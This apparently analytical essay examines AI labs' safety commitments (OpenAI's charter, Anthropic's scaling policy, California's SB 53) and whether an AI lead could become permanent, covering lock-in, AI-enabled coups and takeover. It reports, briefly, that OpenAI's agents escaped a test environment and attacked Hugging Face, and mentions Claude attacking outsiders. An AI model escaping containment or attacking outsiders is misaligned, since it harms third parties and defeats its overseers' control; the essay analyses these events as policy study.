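In April 2018 OpenAI, then still a non-profit, published a charter, the text of which Jack Clark (2018), who then worked there, included in his testimony to Congress. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised in the charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

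Few if any other companies have promised, as OpenAI has, to help a competitor win. The promise also addresses the worry that every founder believes they are the right actor, since it commits OpenAI to give way if someone else turns out to be. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't. OpenAI has not invoked the clause, although Anthropic, which Clark later co-founded, has overtaken it on many measures.

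OpenAI's structure changed much sooner. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, with capped returns for investors, to raise money that a charity could not. In October 2025 it turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose, and removed the cap. Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a stake of about $130 billion and still controls the company's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

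Fortune (2026) also found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings, and had removed every mention of safety from the latest. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal, and it still talks about safety elsewhere. Mission statements are weak evidence in any case. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three claim to work for the benefit of humanity.

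OpenAI would have drifted further from its early commitments without outside intervention. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that Bonta and his Delaware counterpart obtained. Directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and a committee of the non-profit's board can halt a model's release. The company also had to adopt the charter, including the promise to assist a safer rival, which would have lapsed by default under an ordinary for-profit structure.

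The attorneys general could demand all this because state law protects the assets of charities, and OpenAI's founders had made it a charity ten years earlier. That legal form outlasted much of what the founders meant it to protect. A lab that began as an ordinary company would not have needed the attorneys general to approve its restructuring.

The remaining controls have had some effect. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. The controls faced a harder challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Outsiders still do not know whether the committee heard about the earlier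 warning signs.

The committee's independence is also doubtful. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for filling that seat.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that called the company "a much larger force in the world" and reserved the right to change the principles. As Index.vn pointed out, they omit the charter's promise to step aside for a rival. The charter remained on OpenAI's website, so the promise still exists, but the company has published no plan for carrying it out.

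### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

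In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to activate its third level of safeguards, including software that screens questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, 29 months after making it. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to publish safety goals, which the company calls "nonbinding", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic's stated reason in the policy is that if only careful developers paused,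 those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Governments had done less than it hoped, and the highest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Tests of biological risk had also been inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that it was high.

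The Asilomar biologists also loosened their rules, but they did so after experiments had reassured them. Anthropic relaxed its promise while the evidence about risk was becoming less reassuring, and it did so mainly because other developers had not made the same promise, as the theory of selection by competition predicts.

The change can reasonably be defended. The old policy had always let Anthropic revise its commitments, and warned that it might if rivals did not match them. A rule that shuts down a company's main business when a model crosses a threshold also gives staff a strong reason to judge that the model hasn't crossed it. But critics had valued the promise because keeping it would require sacrifice. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then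 loosens commitments further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model once somebody else had released one.

By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals it published under the new policy, including the launch of ambitious research projects on information security. But *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that the company missed a 30-day deadline for explaining how a new model affected its risk assessment. The dispute is about how to read the policy's wording.

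In November 2026 Anthropic offered its shares to the public, which gives it many more investors to satisfy. Yet on 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic acted alone, nine months after giving up its promise to stop unilaterally, which is good evidence that some of the founders' caution survives without a binding rule. But the pause covers only release, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

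### From one company's policy to law

Other companies soon published frameworks of the same kind, and governments later required them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise the White House to test models before release |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies pledge at a summit in Seoul to publish their own |
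| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| September 2026 | Companies sign the White House accord |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to Lawfare, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act apply in full only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU code calls for comparable frameworks, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with Europe's AI Act.

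Making a voluntary document enforceable gives a company a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for legal compliance, and OpenAI did the same in May 2026. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's version watered down. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and to have outsiders test its safeguards. The legal version leaves out the commitment to stop development and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also largely ignores models that OpenAI uses internally, the kind that attacked Hugging Face.

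Even the narrower duties can have some force. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI committed to publishing assessments of risks such as loss of control and then failed to do so. Before that law, SB 53, breaking such a promise would only have embarrassed a company.

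### Whether Anthropic caused the spread

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind's came eight months after it. These dates fit Anthropic's account, but they would also fit if all three companies had been responding to the same pressure.

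Governments were already asking for something similar. The White House had obtained its testing promises two months before Anthropic published its policy, and in autumn 2023 the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped to develop the idea and pitched it to developers, so another company could have adopted it first.

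By March 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Those two hardly compete with Anthropic for researchers, and they had signed the Seoul pledge, which governments organised, so the pledge probably did more than Anthropic's example to persuade them to publish.

Shared staff make the comparison even harder. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and people at both companies had discussed the same dangers for years. If the founders had stayed, they might have argued for a similar policy inside OpenAI. Christiano once led a safety team at OpenAI, and METR grew out of a research centre he founded. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

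Better evidence of one lab's influence would be a rival copying a specific feature soon after that lab introduced it, when regulators had not asked for it. The case of embedded evaluators comes closest to this. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his wider plan within days. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR and three other organisations as its first assessors.

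Anthropic probably deserves some credit here, because the proposal was specific and OpenAI acted within about two months. But the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure to accept outside scrutiny. On 29 September companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Amodei said recommended similar steps across the industry. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

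At Seoul, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adherence to its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Two months later OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic was the last of the three to weaken its position openly, so the other two were not following its lead, and its example had not stopped them.

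Without Anthropic, frontier labs would probably still have published safety frameworks by about 2025, since governments wanted them and METR had a design ready. Anthropic's policy most likely led labs to publish them sooner and in more detail, which is a much smaller effect than setting the industry's standards.

### The MisAnthropic Statement and Amodei's defence

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself yet "races to build it first", and that it is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists signers who rarely agree about AI, including safety researchers, people who want it built as fast as possible, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

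The organisers' main charges, in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), are that Anthropic's attempt to build self-improving AI conflicts with its safety branding, that the company weakened its scaling policy, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Amodei had already answered many of these points in October in a long reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints and summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had listed nine complaints, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his proposal to slow the industry down. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three other matters better, including a letter in which it told Congress that Claude's attacks on outsiders were best understood as the result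 of a misconfigured test.

He mainly argued that Anthropic's sacrifices in the previous year far outweighed Calvin's list. He cited the company's support for SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, its strict filters against biological misuse, and its delay in releasing Claude Mythos. Anthropic had also clashed with the Pentagon, refused to sell to Chinese companies, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these were large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

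Amodei also stands by the "race to the top" and describes one way it works. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and researchers are scarce enough for it to matter. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

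The critics are right about the pledge, although Anthropic announced and explained the change publicly rather than making it "quietly". They are also right that the company is speeding up AI development. Amodei concedes that staying ahead accelerates the field, and says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years.

The record on lobbying is more mixed. According to Amodei, Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. But in October 2026 journalists obtained a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft turned ideas the company had long promoted into a bill and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied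 that a company that circulates a draft is in effect saying what it would accept. An earlier critical post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, asks why Anthropic has consistently opposed rules that would slow every company down. Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry by law only after that criticism.

The choices that put Anthropic at a disadvantage are good evidence that it differs from its rivals but weaker evidence that it changes them, because a company can accept a disadvantage for years without others following. For example, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI stopped supporting chip export controls while Anthropic continued to.

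### Documents spread and promises to stop did not

| Commitment | Early case | What rivals did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic, 2023 | Most large labs followed | California requires it of large developers |
| Filter out help with biological weapons | Anthropic, 2025 | Some companies built similar filters | Voluntary |
| Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI began a pilot two months later | Voluntary |
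| Pause alone if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their commitments depend on others | Anthropic has dropped it |
| Stop competing and assist a safer rival | OpenAI, 2018 | No other frontier lab followed | Still in the charter, but unused |

Commitments have lasted and spread better when they were easier for companies to keep. A safety framework takes some staff time to write, and a company can usually comply with it without delaying a product. Filters are a greater burden because they sometimes block legitimate customers. A long pause could make a company lose its position and would benefit rivals that do not pause.

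Governments have also been more willing to require documents than to restrict releases. California's SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions and follow them as described. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Labs do sometimes stop work when a danger is concrete. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and testing when an unreleased model approached the company's critical level for hacking. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it had updated its Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for such a model. OpenAI itself decided what to pause, when and for how long, as Anthropic did in November.

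Both companies now want limits that would also bind their competitors. Amodei proposes a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Neither proposal has become law.

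## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

AI companies' promises would matter far more if one company could get so far ahead that its rivals became irrelevant. By every public measure, no developer was close to that position in late 2026.

### Leads measured in months

One way to measure a lead is to count the days since a leading model first reached the score that a follower's best model now gets on a common set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

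Other measures give roughly similar lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Who trails whom | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
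| Open-weight behind closed, by length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Chinese behind American, average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

The leading American labs are even closer to one another. Among models released by the end of April 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's best at 159, Google DeepMind's at 157 and Anthropic's at 156. Eight points corresponded to about four months, so the three points between OpenAI and Anthropic correspond to about six weeks, and the margins of error overlap. By December Anthropic led on Raschka's index.

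These figures cover only public models. A lab may have reached the same scores privately months earlier, so its true lead could be longer. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models would make any such private lead harder to see.

It is hard to tell whether the gaps are growing. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, slightly less than its figure for 2026. But Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in under a year, though such short trends often do not last.

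### Distillation and theft

Followers stay close partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the leader's answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers did this for less than $600, using 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's models to train a small model that Meta had released. In a quick comparison, people liked its answers about as much as those of OpenAI's model. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that such copies picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge, so a copy can seem closer to the leader than it is.

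In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the answers of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation. Outsiders can't tell how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation, because Chinese labs also do a lot of their own research and the measured lags reflect both. A model trained only to copy another's answers will usually not pass it, so distillation is more useful for keeping up than for overtaking. It also requires access to the leader's answers, so a leader could cut rivals off by keeping its best model for its own use. The leader would have the strongest reason to do this when the model was speeding up its research.

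A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would immediately have the same model, and companies cannot yet keep out the most capable state hackers. But the rival would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale and to train the next one, just as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after its spies obtained the bomb design.

Rivals that copy a model can also inherit some of the first developer's choices. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, though it could have picked this up from text on the web. But a rival can train away refusals it dislikes, so a copy may keep the original's abilities without its safeguards.

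### When AI speeds up AI research

If progress sped up, a constant lag of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. A four-month lag that equals 8 points on Epoch AI's index implies progress of two points a month. If the leader's models became good enough at research to make its progress four times as fast, and the follower's models reached the same level four months later, the leader would gain 32 points in those four months and the follower would gain 8. The gap would grow from 8 points to 32, which is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

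The follower is still only four months behind, and the gap in capability stops growing once both are moving at the faster speed. It keeps growing only if the leader's better models make each improvement come faster than the last. People who think AI will break the historical pattern expect something like this, which they call an intelligence explosion.

### The RAND model

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a lead in AI would last. His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Some versions add a gap in other capital. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps shrink or grow depending on how they affect one another.

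When hardware is plentiful, two equations determine the outcome. In these equations, *x* is the gap in quality and *z* is the gap in use. Both are logarithms, so zero means parity, and doubling *x* turns a twofold quality advantage into a fourfold one.

change in *x* per year = *ax* + *bz*

change in *z* per year = *cx* + *dz*

The number *a* describes how the quality gap changes by itself. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader build better AI. The number *b* is how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and *c* is how much better AI encourages wider use. Sytsma assumes *d*, which describes how the adoption gap changes by itself, is negative because the economy that adopts AI later tends to catch up. The gaps then keep growing if *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*.

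Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, and *a* × *d* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *b* × *c* is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, *b* × *c* is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the gaps eventually grow by 10% a year. A lead can therefore become self-sustaining even if followers copy the technology steadily. If *a* is positive and *d* is still negative, *a* × *d* is negative and the lead always grows.

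When hardware is scarce, the leader can also stay ahead by earning more, which lets it buy more chips, use its AI more widely and learn more from that use.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps grew in about 79% of runs, and in about half of all runs the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gaps grew, but it did affect how extreme they became. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 62% with a two-year head start.

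### What drives the result

Those percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight had a positive value, and all of those had to diverge. It is more useful to split the runs by whether better AI helped the leader to build better AI:

| Sign of *a* | Runs (approximate) | Reached a hundredfold income gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
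| Positive: AI progress reinforces itself | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Negative: the quality gap closes by itself | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

Of the 82 exceptions, 80 came from the leader spending its extra income on hardware and two from learning through use. In the runs where the gaps grew without reaching a hundredfold, the leader was on average 30% richer after 20 years, a lead that countries have had without dominating others.

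The upper limit of 0.5 for *a* also rests on a guess, because nobody has measured how much of the speed-up from automating research stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. Sytsma assumes a quarter does. He starts from an estimate that better software doubles what a given amount of computing power can do every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He also assumes that automating research makes this four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate, and that half of software progress counts towards the quality of AI in general. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If only 5% stayed with the leader, the rate would be about 0.1, and *x* would take almost seven years to double instead of less than a year and a half.

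Sytsma also assumes that the follower tries no harder to catch up when it is far behind. He acknowledges that if it did, the gap could become very large and then stop growing. He leaves alliances out of the model and assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. His results concern countries or groups of countries, so they don't show that a company could keep a lead over another company in the same country.

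His finding about timing is worrying for any country that falls behind. He tested whether a follower could slow the leader, for example by restricting its chips and supply chains, once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing progress but in only 12% of runs with it.

### How a lead might become permanent

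Sytsma does not claim that such an advantage would be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, goes further and argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a complicated set of goals exactly, and to run institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years or more. It calls a feature of the world locked in when great uncertainty about how that feature will turn out gives way to much less, so a locked-in society can keep changing within a narrow range.

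The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It would:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give that AGI control of the police and the army, or build police and military AI that obeys the constitution;
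3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all;
4. reload the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

Human institutions cannot carry out the last two steps. Judges die, and their successors read the same constitution differently. MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

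Copies make an accidental loss very unlikely. If each of ten copies had a 1% chance of damage in any year, and staff restored damaged copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in 10²⁰. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a shared flaw could affect all of them at once.

MacAskill adds other ways for values to last. Leaders might live indefinitely through medicine or as digital copies, and he imagines Stalin filling the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A regime might also design its citizens to support it, which would remove the need for surveillance. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, new technology would stop disrupting the existing order. These matter less than the AI-run institutions, since an AGI that reliably enforced a constitution would make an immortal ruler unnecessary.

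### Staying in power one step at a time

A government doesn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for the next twenty, and then for forty. Ten terms, each twice as long as the last, add up to more than 10,000 years. If the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each term, they have a 35% chance of lasting that long. If instead their risk of losing power starts at 10% and halves with every term, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it.

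The argument therefore depends on the risk falling faster than the terms lengthen. MacAskill's examples of rulers who tried to entrench themselves include Hitler, Pol Pot and Mary I, who burned Protestants. These cases are good evidence that rulers want to entrench themselves but poor evidence that they succeed, since Mary's successor reversed her policy within a few years and foreign armies removed both Hitler and Pol Pot. AGI might give future rulers much better means of entrenching themselves, but nobody has yet tested them.

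In an estimate published by Forethought, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control, though he is not confident in the estimate. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Cutting it by a third narrows the typical spread by about 18%, so he thinks most of what is now undecided will still be undecided in 2100. Only part of the reduction would depend on who builds AGI first, since some would come from events such as the settlement of space.

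Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he described his treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later argued more fully that permanence is technically possible, which does not establish that anyone would achieve it.

### Whether the AI would keep its developer's values

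Enforcing a constitution for a thousand years requires much better alignment than today's products do. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The AGI would have to apply its makers' wishes to situations they never imagined, and its goals would have to survive all its later learning. Reloading the original AGI would help only if it had the right goals, because reloading would also preserve any mistakes in them.

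Developers cannot yet align AI reliably, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. If alignment fails badly enough for AI to take control from people, MacAskill thinks the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. That civilisation could be permanent, but it would not reflect the values of the company or country that built the AI.

Less dramatic failures also weaken the link to the developer. Today's models learn from much the same human writing through similar training methods, so any two models probably share many habits that neither developer chose.

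MacAskill argues that people who worry about an AI takeover should also be willing to judge between human futures. Calling a takeover bad for the long run means judging that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by people, and he sees no good reason to allow that judgement while refusing to compare a world led by the United States with one led by China. He accepts that human futures may be more like one another than like an AI's, but thinks they could still differ enormously in value. This is a fair reply to someone who refuses to compare human futures at all, but someone who does compare them may still conclude that preventing a takeover matters more than which country leads.

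### Whether a government would take control

A company might not remain in charge of its AI, even if the AI did what its makers intended. The company's data centres need land and electricity, its staff are subject to the law, and it has no army. The atomic scientists similarly had little influence once the bomb was nearly ready. MacAskill says the dominant power could be a company, but he expects it to be a country or an alliance.

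If a government took over, the country's identity would matter more than the lab's. MacAskill suggests that America's founders could shape the far future if the United States builds AGI first and bases its AI-run institutions on the Constitution. Those values would be much older than any AI company. An elected government can also change its aims every few years, so the government in power at the time of the breakthrough might want different things from the one that follows.

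A lab could still have a lasting influence if a government used the lab's models without having time to retrain them. The lab's leaders might also use AI to take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and that AI could replace those people. Taking power would be difficult for a company only six weeks ahead of its nearest competitor, because the government could use the competitor's AI. It would be much easier for a company with a large, secret lead.

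### Whether rivals would keep change possible

In the past, pressure from other countries has been one of the main reasons that regimes did not last. MacAskill considers two ways this pressure could end. One country might come to dominate all the others, or defence might become so much easier than attack that several powers could each hold what they had indefinitely. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until someone invented a way past them, but he thinks such advantages could last once there was little left to invent. Rival powers might also sign treaties that AI enforced on both sides. To trust such a treaty, each side would need to check the goals of the other's AI by inspecting its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably.

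Rivals do not guarantee that the future stays open. But in a stable world of several powers, the first developer would have only a share of the future. If two countries built AGI a few months apart and each locked in its own values, both sets of values would survive, and the first country might gain little more than a larger share.

Whether the first developer could control the whole future therefore depends most on whether a lead of months can grow faster than rivals close it. The rest of the argument would apply almost as well to a country that came second, as long as it was not too far behind. In Sytsma's model, extreme gaps were rare without self-reinforcing progress, and the public record so far shows little sign of such progress. The major open-weight models that Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind the closed frontier when their weights came out. The gap was 71 days for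 Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A sudden acceleration might first appear in a lab's unreleased models, which these comparisons leave out.
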